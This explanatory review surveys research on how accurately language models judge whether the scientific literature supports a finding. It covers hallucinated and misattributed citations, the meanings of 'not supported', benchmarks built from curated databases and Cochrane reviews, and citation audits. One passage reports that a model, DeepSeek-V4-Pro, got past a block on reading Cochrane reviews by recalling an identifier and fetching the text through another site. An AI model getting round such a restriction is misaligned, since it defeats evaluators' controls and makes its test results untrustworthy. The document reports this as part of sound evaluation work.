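# How accurately language models say that the scientific literature supports a finding

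## What it means to say that the literature supports a finding

A *support statement* is a claim that existing publications do, or do not, support a finding or an interpretation. Scientists make such claims in nearly every paper, usually in the discussion, where they compare a new result with older ones, and they normally cite references so that readers can look up the older results. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, also make support statements when a user asks whether a scientific claim holds up. So do *vision-language models*, which take images as well as text and can therefore comment on a graph or a brain scan. A model's statement often has no reference, but it still counts as a support statement and can be right or wrong.

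### One sentence and its parts

The sentence "reduced hippocampal volume in this patient group is consistent with previous studies" contains a finding (the hippocampus, a brain structure important for memory, is smaller on average in these patients than in a comparison group), a body of publications ("previous studies", of unstated number, date and method) and a phrase relating the two ("is consistent with"). The phrase is the most ambiguous part, because it can mean that earlier researchers measured the same thing in similar patients and got the same result, or merely that nothing they published rules the finding out. Only the first meaning implies *direct evidence*, which is a publication that tests the same relation as the finding being judged, in comparable conditions.

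Whether the literature supports the example sentence also depends on who "this patient group" is. Suppose the patients have depression. In *Subcortical brain alterations in major depressive disorder*, the international ENIGMA consortium pooled brain scans from 1,728 patients and 7,199 healthy controls. The patients' hippocampi were 1.24% smaller on average, a difference of 0.14 standard deviations, so the two groups overlapped almost entirely. The difference was 1.44% in patients with recurrent depression, while the researchers detected no difference from controls in patients in their first episode. The example sentence therefore has direct support if the patients have recurrent depression, but it fits poorly with this meta-analysis if they are in a first episode.

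Other work on first episodes has produced mixed results. *Insular and Hippocampal Gray Matter Volume Reductions*, a single study, reports smaller volumes in the hippocampal region in first-episode patients too. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Reduced Brain Gray Matter Volume in Patients With First-Episode Major Depressive Disorder*, pooled 19 studies of such patients because earlier results, including those of meta-analyses, were inconsistent.

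### Where a model's version of the sentence comes from

A model can say that the literature supports a finding *closed-book*, that is, from what it learned from publications in training, with no search and no supplied documents. *Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?* (Ai, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used a closed-book prompt that in effect asked for such a statement without a source. The model had to choose SUPPORT if its knowledge of the scientific literature supported the claim, and REFUTE if that knowledge contradicted the claim or if no known experimental evidence substantiated it. The required output had fields for the verdict and a sentence or two of reasoning, but none for a reference.

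The user may instead supply the documents, in which case "previous studies" covers whatever the user pasted in. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software searches a collection of documents and gives the results to the model before it answers. The collection, the wording of the query and the number of results then limit the evidence the sentence can rest on. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) describes other designs, in which the model writes its answer first and a later step looks for evidence to attach. The reader may see the same words in all these cases.

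### How a support statement fails

The most obvious failure is a statement that names no source. *Grounding* is the relation between a statement and identifiable evidence that supports it, and "consistent with previous studies", without a citation, identifies no evidence. Anyone who wants to check the statement has to search the literature from scratch.

The cited source may also not exist. *Citation existence* refers to whether the cited publication is real, and it needs a detailed definition because invented references often contain real components. *CiteAudit* (2026), a benchmark for reference checking, considers title, authors, link or identifier, venue and year, and counts a citation as hallucinated if no authoritative record matches all the essential fields. A real title listed with the wrong authors can therefore count as hallucinated, but a formatting error does not.

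*Claim support* means that the cited publication contains what the sentence attributes to it, at the same strength and scope. A real reference can still lack this support, which is why *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) treats locating a source and attributing it as distinct capabilities. One of several ways claim support can fail is that the source contains something else. *Significance and implications of accurate and proper citations in clinical research studies*, a paper about human authors, lists cases in which the cited article never mentions the fact and cases in which it reaches the opposite conclusion.

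Sometimes the *source supports only a weaker claim* than the citing sentence makes. In *SemanticCite*, Haan (2025) gives the example of a sentence saying that exercise "guarantees" a 50% cut in cardiovascular risk, when the source reports a cut of up to 50% in some studies and says that results vary. Haan grades this "partially supported"; the other grades are "supported", "unsupported" and "uncertain". The boundaries between grades are not sharp. Haan grades the claim that vitamin D prevents all cases of osteoporosis as "uncertain", although the source describes varying effectiveness and a stricter grader would call the claim overstated. A similar overstatement about the hippocampus would be to claim "marked shrinkage in depression" and cite the ENIGMA figure of 1.24%.

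In other cases, the *source is not comparable*. The paper is real and the summary accurate, but the patients, measurement or conditions differ from those of the finding at issue. For example, the ENIGMA result for recurrent depression might be cited to support a result in first-episode patients. Peng and Feng (2026) treat this as a separate question in *When fluency outpaces provenance*, a conceptual analysis of AI health information. They ask whether the source exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it is adequate for the user's context and intended action.

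Finally, every reference can pass all of these checks even when *contrary work is left out*. The review *The Role of Neural Plasticity in Depression* describes reduced hippocampal volume in both first and recurrent episodes. A model can cite this real paper accurately for first-episode patients and still omit the ENIGMA null result. Human authors also cite selectively. *Selective citation in scientific literature* reports that, in research on bisphenol A, a chemical used in plastics, publications concluding that the chemical harms health were 1.5 times more likely to be cited than negative ones.

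Readers will not find an omission of this kind by opening the listed references. Finding it takes *consensus verification*, which means deciding where the literature as a whole stands on a claim. Ai and colleagues write document-guided verification as v = f(C, d), where the verdict v depends on the claim C and a single passage d. They write consensus verification as v = f(C, D), where D is a set of passages that the system must itself select from the open literature, including choosing which papers to read and how many.

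### Support, use and truth

Claim support concerns the relation between a sentence and a document. *Citation faithfulness* concerns what happened inside the model: whether it used the cited source in producing the statement. Wallat and colleagues illustrate the gap with the question of Germany's capital. A model answers "Berlin" and cites a document stating that Berlin is the capital. It may have taken the answer from the document. It may equally have had the answer from training and picked out a document that agreed. The output is the same either way, and so is claim support. The name for the second case is *post-rationalisation*: writing a statement first and then attaching a source that seems to fit. (Wallat and colleagues build claim support into their formal definition of faithfulness, adding the condition that the document causally affected the statement. Keeping the two apart makes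 it easier to see which one a given test measures.)

*Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) shows that matching words can be enough to make a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, cite the wrong passage. When asked who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*, the model named Heath Ledger and cited a passage about him. The researchers then copied four words of that answer into the plot summary of a Batman television episode, which has nothing to do with the film, and asked again. The model gave the same answer but cited the episode summary instead, even though the Ledger passage was still there.

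Unfaithful citation does no harm to a reader who only wants to know whether a finding has published support, as long as the cited source supports it. It matters more to a reader who takes the citation as a record of how the model reached its verdict, since a reference added afterwards to justify the verdict doesn't show how the model reached it.

Neither property makes the finding true. Wallat and colleagues note that a wrong answer can have a correct citation if the cited document is mistaken. For example, ProClaim-eval, a dataset that Ai and colleagues built from expert-maintained databases, includes the claim that the nuclide niobium-86 has an isomeric state (a relatively long-lived excited state of the nucleus) with a half-life of about 56.3 seconds. Physicists had reported such a state, but later work showed that it does not exist. A citation to the original report would pass checks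 of existence and claim support, but consensus verification should reject the claim. A true finding may also have no published support because nobody has investigated it yet.

### Four meanings of "not supported"

The negative form of the statement is more ambiguous than the positive one. "The literature does not support reduced hippocampal volume in these patients" might mean that studies of such patients contradict the finding. It might mean that studies tested the finding without a clear result, because they disagree or were too small to detect a modest difference. It could also mean that nobody has tested the finding, or that this search missed a study that exists. The first two meanings can be hard to tell apart. For example, the ENIGMA consortium did not detect a difference in first-episode patients (583 of them, according to its later review *ENIGMA MDD*), which is evidence against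 a large effect but does not exclude a small one.

*When Absence Is Evidence* (Min, Edemacu and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact condition for when a search that finds no support justifies answering "no". The evidence must cover its scope completely, and everything the question asks about must fall within that scope. Otherwise the right answer is "unknown".

Min and colleagues give an example in which a model must say whether any paper at a conference, across all tracks, had a title containing "calibrated retrieval". The model gets the same list of titles each time, none containing the phrase, but the description of the list changes. If the list is described as the official index of the whole conference, the correct answer is "no". If it is described as the top 20 results of a keyword search, or as a complete index of the main track only, the correct answer is "unknown". They call an unjustified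 "no" *over-closure* and an unnecessary "unknown" *under-closure*.

By that standard, most claims that "no previous study has shown this" are too strong. A search that returns a few abstracts is incomplete, as a keyword search is, and a model answering without search has no list of studies to cite. Complete indexes exist for conference titles and drug labels, but not for all measurements of the hippocampus.

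The natural solution is *abstention*, which means answering "uncertain" or "not enough evidence" instead of giving a verdict. The method in *Knowing When Not to Answer* (Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban, 2026) splits a scientific claim into minimal conditions, checks each against the available evidence, and then supports the claim, refutes it or abstains. Automated systems have done poorly on such categories. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) reports that no system in the second AVeriTeC shared task, a public fact-checking contest, scored above 0.1 on the classes for insufficient and for conflicting evidence.

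### Two rules for scoring silence

Anyone who tests models on these verdicts has to decide how to label a claim when a search finds no evidence for it, and published rules differ. For ProClaim-eval, Ai and colleagues use REFUTE when the evidence contradicts the claim or when a thorough search finds nothing that substantiates it. They reserve UNCERTAIN, which they treat as abstention, for cases where relevant evidence doesn't resolve the question. They reason that a claim carries the burden of proof, much as a statistician keeps the null hypothesis until the data give grounds to reject it. They add that REFUTE means the evidence doesn't warrant accepting the claim, not necessarily that the claim is false.

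Saeed and Razniewski (2026), in *LLMpedia*, take the opposite approach. They had models write encyclopedia articles closed-book, then used a *model judge*, a language model that grades or decides on claims, answers or papers, to check individual claims against Wikipedia and selected websites rather than the research literature. They instruct the judge to choose "refuted" only if the evidence contains a statement incompatible with the claim. If a claim dates a school's founding to 1920 and the evidence dates it to 1850, the verdict is "refuted". If the evidence shows only that the school is in Paris and offers art programmes, the verdict must be "insufficient". Their software also changes "refuted" to "insufficient" whenever the judge's explanation contains a phrase such as "does not mention".

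Suppose a radiologist reports reduced hippocampal volume in patients with a rare metabolic disorder. A thorough search finds papers on the disorder, but none includes hippocampal measurements. A model answers that the literature refutes the finding. That answer is right under the ProClaim-eval rule but wrong under the LLMpedia rule, where the correct label is "insufficient". If the model had answered "not enough evidence", the two scores would have been reversed.

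| What a thorough search turns up | Label under the rule of Ai and colleagues | Label under the rule of Saeed and Razniewski |
|---|---|---|
| A study that contradicts the finding | REFUTE | refuted |
| Evidence that bears on the finding only in part | UNCERTAIN | insufficient |
| Equally credible studies that disagree | UNCERTAIN | no specific instruction |
| No study that tested the finding | REFUTE | insufficient |

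Each rule suits a different question. A curator deciding whether an entry belongs in a database can reasonably treat an empty search as a "no". A patient or journalist who reads that the literature "refutes" something will assume that somebody tested it and found otherwise, so the LLMpedia rule is safer for them. The analogy with null hypotheses does not quite justify the word REFUTE, since a statistician who fails to reject the null has not refuted the alternative.

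Whether missing evidence counts as refutation can greatly change the reported figures. For articles by the model gpt-5-mini on subjects that Wikipedia covers, Saeed and Razniewski count 68.4% of claims as supported, 30.5% as insufficient and 1.2% as refuted. If missing evidence counted as refutation, the refuted share of the same claims could rise to 31.7%. That is an upper limit, because some of the "insufficient" claims had partial evidence and a single encyclopedia article is hardly a thorough search.

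In ProClaim-eval, the rule affects the answer key less than its wording suggests. Most of the REFUTE claims have positive grounds, such as a curator's stated objection or a later disproof, and for one large subset Ai and colleagues dropped entries that curators had rejected only for lack of primary evidence. The rule has more effect on the systems under test, which receive it as an instruction. Ai and colleagues observed that Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave too many REFUTE verdicts when it had only a few abstracts to read, treating a thin search as thorough.

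## Tests of model verdicts against what experts say the literature shows

To find out how often support statements are right, researchers need claims that experts have already judged to be supported or refuted by the literature. ProClaim-eval, which Ai and colleagues released in October 2026, contains 718 such claims from five databases. The right verdict is SUPPORT for 403 of them and REFUTE for 315.

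### From database entries to labels

Ai and colleagues inferred each label from how curators had handled a database entry, because the databases hold no verdicts on sentences. The largest group, 305 claims, comes from ConnectomeDB, a list of the molecule pairs (a ligand and its receptor) through which cells signal to each other. A claim is labeled SUPPORT if the curators added the pair in 2025 with at least two supporting publications, and REFUTE if they removed the pair from the 2020 release for a specific reason, such as the evidence coming from a retracted paper or the two molecules meeting inside a cell.

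SIGNOR, a database of proteins that activate or inhibit other proteins, supplies 101 claims. Three experts checked interactions against the papers and settled disagreements by majority vote or discussion, which left 65 claims. Ai and colleagues then made 36 more by swapping "activates" and "inhibits", so more than half of the 63 false SIGNOR claims describe a real interaction but reverse activation and inhibition.

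The 125 claims from ExTRI concern proteins that switch genes on or off. SUPPORT labels usually rest on more papers than REFUTE labels. A claim is labeled SUPPORT only if at least five papers agree on the direction of the effect. It is labeled REFUTE only if every sentence the experts read about that protein and gene denies the effect, and usually only one paper does so.

The last two groups come from the NASA Exoplanet Archive and NUBASE, the nuclear physics table that the niobium-86 example came from. The 102 claims from the archive each say that some object is a planet orbiting a given star. True claims are about confirmed planets, and false ones are about candidates that turned out to be something else. The 85 claims from NUBASE are about either established nuclear states, which make the claims true, or states that physicists reported and later disproved, which make them false. Only eight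 of the NUBASE claims are false.

### Verdicts from memory

Ai and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash closed-book on each claim, with extended reasoning switched off. They report *agreement*, the share of all claims on which the model's verdict matches the label, and the *abstention rate*, the share on which the model answered UNCERTAIN. On the remaining claims, the model gave a wrong verdict or its output failed. For Sonnet on SIGNOR, this share is 1 − 0.63 − 0.26 = 0.11.

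| Subset | Sonnet 4.6: agreement | abstention | wrong | Gemini 2.5 Flash: agreement | abstention | wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIGNOR | 0.63 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.59 | 0.26 | 0.15 |
| ConnectomeDB | 0.53 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.57 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| ExTRI | 0.21 | 0.66 | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.56 | 0.21 |
| NUBASE | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.07 | 0.62 |
| NASA | 0.07 | 0.89 | 0.04 | 0.46 | 0.03 | 0.51 |

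The first two rows, SIGNOR and ConnectomeDB, are the most informative. Sonnet gave a verdict rather than abstaining on about three-quarters of the claims in each, and 15% of those verdicts were wrong on SIGNOR and 29% on ConnectomeDB. Always answering REFUTE would score 0.62 for agreement on SIGNOR, and always answering SUPPORT would score 0.60 on ConnectomeDB. Both scores are higher than either model's, though the comparison is a little harsh because a fixed answer never abstains.

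The other three rows need a warning. Before releasing the dataset, Ai and colleagues removed from ExTRI, NUBASE and the NASA group the claims that gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, answered correctly from memory in all of five trials. They wanted claims that require a search. Low closed-book scores on these subsets are therefore partly built in and do not measure what the models know about gene regulation or astronomy in general. (SIGNOR lost its easiest true claims in the same way. ConnectomeDB had no such filter.)

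In NUBASE, though, the filter removed only 7 of 84 true claims. Even if Sonnet had answered all 7 correctly, its agreement would have risen only from 0.05 to about 0.12. The true claims in NUBASE are about states that physicists discovered in 2015 or later, which few texts in a model's training data are likely to mention.

Both models faced the same claims, so the filter does not explain the difference between them. On NUBASE, Sonnet abstained almost every time and made almost no errors, while Gemini abstained on 7% of claims and was wrong on 62%. Gemini's agreement was higher, 0.31 against 0.05, but Sonnet is clearly safer for anyone who intends to act on the verdicts.

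### One good abstract, or five from a search

Ai and colleagues also tested Sonnet with abstracts on the 406 claims from SIGNOR and ConnectomeDB. Agreement was 60.3% when Sonnet was given a single abstract that experts had used as the reference for the claim, and 52.2% when it was given the top five abstracts from Semantic Scholar, an academic search engine. The closed-book results for the same two subsets combine to about 55%, so Sonnet did slightly worse with the five retrieved abstracts than with none.

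Sonnet's share of wrong verdicts changed more than its agreement did. By the same calculation, wrong verdicts rose from about 19% of claims closed-book to about 36% with five abstracts, because Sonnet abstained less and was wrong more often when it gave a verdict. Gemini 2.5 Flash followed the same pattern on ConnectomeDB, where its wrong verdicts rose from 22% to 45% of claims.

Most of the errors were failures to recognise supported claims. Ai and colleagues report both accuracy and balanced accuracy, which is the average of the success rates on SUPPORT and REFUTE claims. These two scores give an approximate value for each rate. On ConnectomeDB, Sonnet recognised roughly 40% of the supported claims and 70% of the refuted ones from memory. When given five abstracts, it recognised roughly 20% of the supported claims and 90% of the refuted ones.

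The documents and the instructions both contributed to this excess of REFUTE verdicts. An abstract summarises a whole paper, so it often leaves out the one interaction that the claim is about, and a search also returns papers that tested something else on the same molecules. Sonnet then applied the ProClaim-eval rule for empty searches, even though five abstracts are not a thorough search. UNCERTAIN would often have been the better answer, and the LLMpedia rule would probably have reduced the excess.

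Retrieval improved some results and worsened others. On ExTRI, it raised Sonnet's agreement from 0.21 to 0.60, but also raised wrong verdicts from 0.13 to 0.34. On the NASA claims, it raised Gemini's abstentions from 3% to 51% and reduced wrong verdicts from 51% to 11%. Systems that keep searching after the first results generally did better than either fixed method.

### The conclusions of Cochrane reviews

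Cochrane, an international non-profit organisation, publishes systematic reviews in which experts collect the studies on a medical treatment question, judge their quality and state a conclusion. Polzak, Lozano and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?*, tested whether models reach the same conclusions from the same studies.

Their dataset, MedEvidence, has 284 questions from 100 Cochrane reviews. Each question asks whether an outcome, such as the risk of stroke, is higher under one treatment than under another. A model can answer "higher", "lower", "no difference", "uncertain effect" (the reviewers analysed data but could not reach a conclusion) or "insufficient data" (no study had enough data to analyse). The last two answers separate two meanings of "not supported". The researchers gave 25 models the studies the reviewers had used,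 in full where licences allowed and as abstracts otherwise.

The best model, DeepSeek V3, matched the reviewers on 62.4% of questions, and GPT-4.1 on 60.4%. Both models date from before mid-2025. Three independent clinicians given the same material averaged 71.7% on 20 questions each, taking about ten minutes per question. Part of the shortfall comes from incomplete texts and from the difficulty of redoing a review quickly, since the original reviewers had far more time. When five of the models answered from memory, GPT-4.1 mini scored highest, at 42.8%, and DeepSeek V3 fell to 32.4%, compared with 20% for guessing.

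All the models did worst when the right answer was "uncertain effect", which they seldom chose. One such question was how daily testing compared with ten days of isolation for school contacts of people with Covid-19, counting all infections confirmed by a PCR test. DeepSeek V3 answered "no difference" because the only trial it was given had found similar rates of *symptomatic* infection (a ratio of 0.96, with a confidence interval from 0.75 to 1.22). No model gave the reviewers' answer. The reviewers had called the evidence inconclusive because test data were missing for staff at many schools and the interval was wide.

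On another question, DeepSeek V3 read a paper accurately but reached the wrong verdict. In a trial of methylphenidate for fatigue in Parkinson's disease, fatigue fell in both groups, but the fall was significant only in the treated group. DeepSeek V3 concluded that the drug reduces fatigue. The reviewers compared the two groups' improvements directly and found no difference. A sentence that reported only the fall in the treated group and cited the trial would pass a check for claim support, but that fall does not show whether the drug works better than placebo.

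Polzak and colleagues also find that models do much better when the individual studies agree with the review. DeepSeek V3 scored 92.45% when every study agreed and 41.21% when none did. They infer from this gap that models are not sceptical enough of weak studies. The measure is partly circular, because a study counted as agreeing only if DeepSeek V3, reading it alone, gave the review's answer. Two clinicians who repeated a sample of these judgements agreed with the model 74% of the time. The trend is therefore probably real, but 92.45% overstates how well the model does on easy questions.

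Newer models do not seem to have removed the weakness on missing evidence. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Evidence-Based Clinical Question Answering* (2025) tested GPT-5 on questions from Cochrane abstracts. GPT-5 did well on affirmative answers, but on 1,054 questions whose correct answer was "No evidence" its F1 score was 0.33. (F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and a perfect score is 1.)

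### Letting the model find the evidence

*Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (Jung, Diniz and colleagues, 2026) includes the search for studies, which MedEvidence leaves out. The researchers turned 9,107 Cochrane reviews into questions and had eight models and research agents search the web and write a conclusion for each. Software hid the reviews and any search results dated after each review, to keep the systems from copying the answer.

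The researchers scored a model's conclusion by splitting it into single facts and comparing these with the review. Precision is the share of the model's facts that the review supports, multiplied by 1 minus the share that it contradicts. If a model writes ten facts, of which the review supports six and contradicts one, precision is 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. Recall is the share of facts in the reviewers' conclusion that the model's text covers. The best system, OpenAI's o3-deep-research, reached an F1 of 0.337.

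In that score, a true statement lowers precision if the review does not contain it, and an omission lowers recall. A short, accurate answer can therefore score badly, and the score does not mean that two-thirds of what the system wrote was false. The grading is also imperfect. On precision, a model judge agreed with two medical experts about 70% of the time, and the experts agreed with each other 69% of the time.

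Scores rose by between 0.020 and 0.172 when the systems could open the reviews, so some of their apparent skill at weighing evidence came from finding existing summaries. One model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, bypassed the block on the reviews by recalling a review's identifier from training and fetching the text through another website. Jung and colleagues closed that route. They also tested consumer services, including Google AI Overview and OpenEvidence, a tool for clinicians, without blocking access to the reviews. These services scored between 0.361 and 0.522, and some of their conclusions contradicted publicly available reviews.

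### False claims that cite real studies

People who make misleading health claims often cite a real paper as support. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Ghafoor, Manzoor and Hou (2026) tested models on 84 such claims from the MissciPlus dataset, all false or misleading. Expert reviewers for the website Health Feedback had already explained why the study cited for each claim does not support it. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Qwen3-32B judged each claim three times, answering "Correct", "Incorrect" or "Not Enough Information". They worked from memory, from selected passages or from the full study, with either a short prompt or a detailed one with explicit fact-checking instructions.

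| Model | Material and prompt | Rejected the claim | Endorsed it | Not enough information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | From memory | 84.9% | 7.5% | 7.5% |
| GPT-5 | Full study, short prompt | 32.5% | 20.6% | 46.8% |
| GPT-5 | Full study, detailed prompt | 74.6% | 15.9% | 9.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | From memory | 76.6% | 12.7% | 9.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Full study, short prompt | 19.8% | 32.1% | 45.6% |
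| Claude Opus 4.7 | Full study, detailed prompt | 44.6% | 38.6% | 15.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | From memory | 82.1% | 4.8% | 8.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | Full study, short prompt | 39.7% | 30.6% | 29.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | Full study, detailed prompt | 73.4% | 23.8% | 2.8% |

Given the same study, GPT-5 rejected 32.5% of the claims with the short prompt and 74.6% with the detailed one. Claude Opus 4.7 endorsed more than a third of the false claims even with the full study and the detailed prompt. It gave the same verdict in all three runs, so asking it again would not have exposed the errors.

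Every model rejected the most claims when it had nothing to read (the memory condition), but this is weak evidence of knowledge. The set contains no true claims, so a model that answered "Incorrect" to everything would score 100%, and the Health Feedback reviews may have been in the models' training data. It is harder to dismiss the finding that all three models endorsed more false claims with the cited study than without it, although the prompt for the memory condition was also worded differently.

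In ProClaim-eval, extra documents made Sonnet reject too many true claims, whereas here they were associated with more acceptance of false ones. This may be because the abstracts in ProClaim-eval often did not mention the interaction in the claim, while a study cited for a false claim usually covers the same topic and reports something similar. In both cases, the models may have responded to how closely the text resembled the claim and given too little weight to what the study could establish. Neither study tested that explanation, and the two used different models and instructions.

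Ghafoor and colleagues then examined whether models that rejected a claim did so for the experts' reasons. They broke each explanation into separate arguments, each consisting of the study's setting and findings, a premise that exposes the mismatch with the claim, and one of nine fallacy labels, such as "hasty generalization". An argument matched the experts' reasoning if the label was the same and three model judges rated the rest as similar enough. Matches made up 19.0% of GPT-5's arguments, 11.9% of Claude's and 10.2% of Qwen's. GPT-5 gave at least one matching argument for 32.1% of the 84 claims, Claude for 8.3% and Qwen for 15.5%.

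Most of the other arguments were still acceptable. On a claim about hydroxychloroquine, for example, GPT-5 identified the same hasty generalisation as the experts and added that the claim left out relevant evidence, which the study confirmed. The researchers accepted 80% to 87% of each model's arguments, counting both matched arguments and valid alternatives. These figures are generous, because the three models under test also judged relevance and sufficiency, and one of the researchers, who knew which model had written what, rechecked the arguments that had failed an automatic comparison with the study. That recheck raised the share of all Qwen's arguments that were unmatched but true to the study from 49.6% to 81.1%.

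### Brain-imaging findings with no direct literature

The example of reduced hippocampal volume comes from brain imaging, where direct evidence is often missing. *CONFIRM* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, November 2026) introduced NeuroClaimBench, a set of 489 brain-imaging claims that software can test on existing scans. The set includes 172 controls that are negative by design. For the other 317 claims, the researchers searched evidence collected from PubMed, the main index of biomedical papers, for a study of exactly the same contrast, with the same population, imaging method, outcome and direction. They found no direct evidence for 221 (70%).

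That share partly reflects the fact that GPT-5.5 invented many of the questions. It also reflects a strict standard, which required two models to judge independently that an article tested the exact contrast. Software can easily produce a specific, testable brain-imaging finding that nobody has published on. For such a finding, both "consistent with previous studies" and "contradicted by previous studies" would be unsupported. Wei and colleagues left the 221 claims out of their scores, so the benchmark does not measure how often models would say either.

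The labels for the remaining 96 claims come from the literature. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash each assessed the evidence, Claude Opus 4.8 broke ties, and neuroimaging experts reviewed and finalised the labels. Wei and colleagues call 47 of the labels strict and the other 49 provisional, because the models agreed less on those. Only three of the strict labels used in scoring are negative. GPT-5.5 was also one of the judges tested, so the labels are not fully independent of it.

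Unlike in the tests above, the judge here decides whether a finding deserves to appear in a report, after seeing the statistics from an analysis, including its replication in a second group of people. The most revealing cases are the 150 main controls, each of which the researchers deliberately gave a flaw. In 42 of them the flaw is a *site confound*, meaning that the two groups come mostly from different scanning sites, so a difference between scanners can look like an effect of disease. The judges received a figure for how strongly site was associated with group.

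GPT-5.5, asked directly, endorsed 29% of the 150 flawed findings. A panel in which GPT-5.5 played a biostatistician, a clinical neuroscientist and a methodology expert endorsed 23%. Nearly all the endorsed findings had site confounds. The panel endorsed 79% of the site-confounded findings and GPT-5.5 alone endorsed almost all of them, although the material they had read included a warning about the confound. Both rejected almost all the findings with other flaws, such as random group labels or samples that were too small. A filter that accepted any result with p < 0.05 in the expected direction in every dataset endorsed 28%, about as many as GPT-5.5 alone.

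Wei and colleagues propose that fixed rules, rather than the model, make the decision. In their system, CONFIRM, the model writes an analysis plan in advance, and the rules check the result for confounds, statistical power, replication and other requirements. CONFIRM endorsed at most 3% of the flawed findings, largely because the flaws violate the requirements that its rules check. The GPT-5.5 judges' errors do not depend on this overlap between the flaws and the rules.

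The strictest version of CONFIRM also rejected 30 of 51 findings that the literature supports, and 26 of those 30 failed to replicate in the second dataset. Replication required p < 0.05 in the same direction, and a real effect can fail that test in a small dataset. Even so, the result is a reminder that a model can agree with the label "supported by the literature" and be wrong about the brain, because the label describes publications.

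### What agreement with curators can show

An expert label is the best available measure of whether the literature supports a finding, but it reflects the literature at the time of labeling. The 121 false claims from ConnectomeDB were all in the 2020 release. A test built from that release would have counted them as true, and a model that learned them from the database or the original papers would have passed. Some of the errors that Ai and colleagues count may therefore come from models accurately reproducing older literature.

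Their labels also cannot show whether a model abstains in the right places. They left out nuclear states of uncertain existence and planets that the archive flags as controversial, so every claim has a definite answer and UNCERTAIN never matches the label. In MedEvidence, "uncertain effect" can be the correct answer, and the models chose it too rarely. Sonnet's many abstentions on ProClaim-eval do not contradict this result, because in that task it had no documents and the claims were hard to know from memory.

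These error rates don't directly apply to everyday use. The researchers chose claims that were recent, hard, misleading or deliberately flawed, so a user who asks about a well-known finding will probably get a right answer more often. But the models in these tests had to choose a verdict from a short list, which a model doesn't have to do when it writes "this is consistent with previous studies" in the middle of a paragraph. None of the researchers measured how often models write that phrase unprompted or how often it is true when they do.

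## Audits of the sources that models give for their statements

If a model names its sources, readers can use them to check its statement about how well the literature supports a finding, even when no expert has judged that finding. An audit checks many answers this way, testing whether the cited sources exist and whether they support the model's statements. It does not show whether the model used those sources.

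### How an audit works

The auditor first splits an answer into checkable statements and matches the citations to them. The auditor then follows each citation's link or looks up its identifier to check whether it leads to a real publication, reads all or part of that publication, and records whether it supports the statement fully, partly or not at all. In large audits, a language model does most of the reading and grading, and people check a sample of its grades.

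*Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which Claude Opus 5 wrote that a pregnant patient should be told about taking 81 mg of aspirin a day, from 12 weeks' gestation, to lower her risk of pre-eclampsia. The model attached a quote from a clinical guideline that gives the dose and the purpose but not the starting week, so the quote only partly supports the sentence. An auditor who had split the sentence in two would have recorded one fully supported statement and one unsupported statement, so support rates from audits with different splitting rules are hard to compare.

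Software faults can distort the result much more. *OpenBioRQ* (Jeong, 2026) describes two. Databases sometimes reject requests from a program that sends too many, and Jeong's first pass recorded those rejections as missing papers, which inflated the count of invented references more than tenfold. Another bug reduced about 11% of the extracted claims to bare reference fragments. With no claim to assess, the model judge tended to answer "not supported". Jeong corrected both faults before reporting the final rates.

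The automated audit of medical answers goes back to SourceCheckup (Wu and colleagues, 2025). Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues (2026) summarise its results in *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* For seven models, 50% to 90% of responses were not fully supported by the sources they cited. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of individual statements were unsupported.

The response-level figure looks worse partly because a single unsupported statement fails the whole response. If 30% of statements lack support and the failures are independent, a response with two statements passes 49% of the time (0.7 × 0.7) and a response with five passes 17% of the time. Real failures probably cluster in certain responses, which would make the pass rate fall less steeply with length, but a long response is still more likely to fail than a short one of the same quality.

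### References from memory and references from a search

Language models still invent many references when they cannot search. *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models* (Seifi and Seyfi, 2026) reports a test of GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-4 with search switched off. On March 10, 2026, each model gave ten references on each of ten topics in neurocritical care. Two specialists checked all 300 references without knowing which model had produced them. They found that 28.3% did not exist and that 55.0% had at least one error, counting small ones such as a wrong page number.

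Grok-4 invented 50% of its references, GPT-5.3 27% and DeepSeek-V3 8%. The rates also varied by topic. Grok-4 invented none of its ten references on raised pressure in the skull but nine of ten on brain monitoring. Each model answered only once per topic, so the topic figures are unreliable.

Invented references lacked an identifier more often than the others did (54.1% compared with 26.0%). But three invented references had an identifier that led to a real publication, which would have reassured a reader who only clicked the link.

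*Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* (Zhao, Tang and Qian, 2026) used prompts closer to a request for a support statement. Four older models (Claude Sonnet, GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 14B) answered 144 questions in forms such as "What evidence supports...", closed-book, with a paragraph and a reference list. Software looked up all 17,443 references in two scholarly databases and compared title, authors, year and venue. With the basic prompt, it confirmed 38.1% of Claude Sonnet's references and 23.5% of GPT-4o's. The highest rate under any prompt was 47.5%, for Claude Sonnet when asked for a survey of the topic.

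A reference that cannot be confirmed may still be real. Zhao and colleagues put weak matches in a separate "unresolved" class. With the basic prompt, 46.2% of Claude Sonnet's references were classed as unresolved and 15.7% as "fabricated". They checked 35 unresolved references from across all the models by hand and found that 16 did not exist, 4 did, and 15 remained unclear. If the same proportions hold for Claude Sonnet, it invented about 37% of its references with that prompt.

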